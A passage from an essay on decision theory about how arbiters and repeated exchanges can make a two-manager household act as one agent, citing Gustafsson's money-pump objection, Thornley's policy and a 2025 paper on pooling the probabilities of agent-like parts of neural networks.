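A weak arbiter can enforce only small exchanges. If a manager who breaks a promise loses the equivalent of $8, the managers can rely on an exchange that requires one of them to give up $7, but not one that requires giving up $10. The household then behaves like one agent in small matters and like two in large ones. A woman with transfer costs does the opposite, since she ignores small differences between her accounts and corrects large ones.

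The managers might not need an arbiter if the same exchanges recurred every year and one breach would end them for good. Keeping his promise costs the food manager $10 now and brings him a net $10 in every later year, which is worthwhile if he values each year at least half as much as the one before. The personal rules that Bernheim and colleagues describe rely on a similar threat.

Gustafsson's objection also applies to these contracts, because by February the January exchange is in the past. The problem is bigger here than it is for Thornley's policy. Under that policy, an agent only has to choose in a certain way between options it can't rank, whereas the contract requires the food manager to do something he clearly doesn't want to do. So completing a committee's preferences takes more enforcement than protecting an agent with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

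An arbiter also can't always find terms that everyone welcomes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a group of agents, each represented by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and examines when pooling these probabilities can leave every member better off. This is impossible if there are only two outcomes, or if the pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. With three or more outcomes, averaging the logarithms of the probabilities can achieve it. A single division of $100 between food and clothes is like the two-outcome case, in that one manager's gain is the other's loss. To get both to agree, the arbiter has to bring in something else, such as the exchange in February, and then make sure that the food manager pays.
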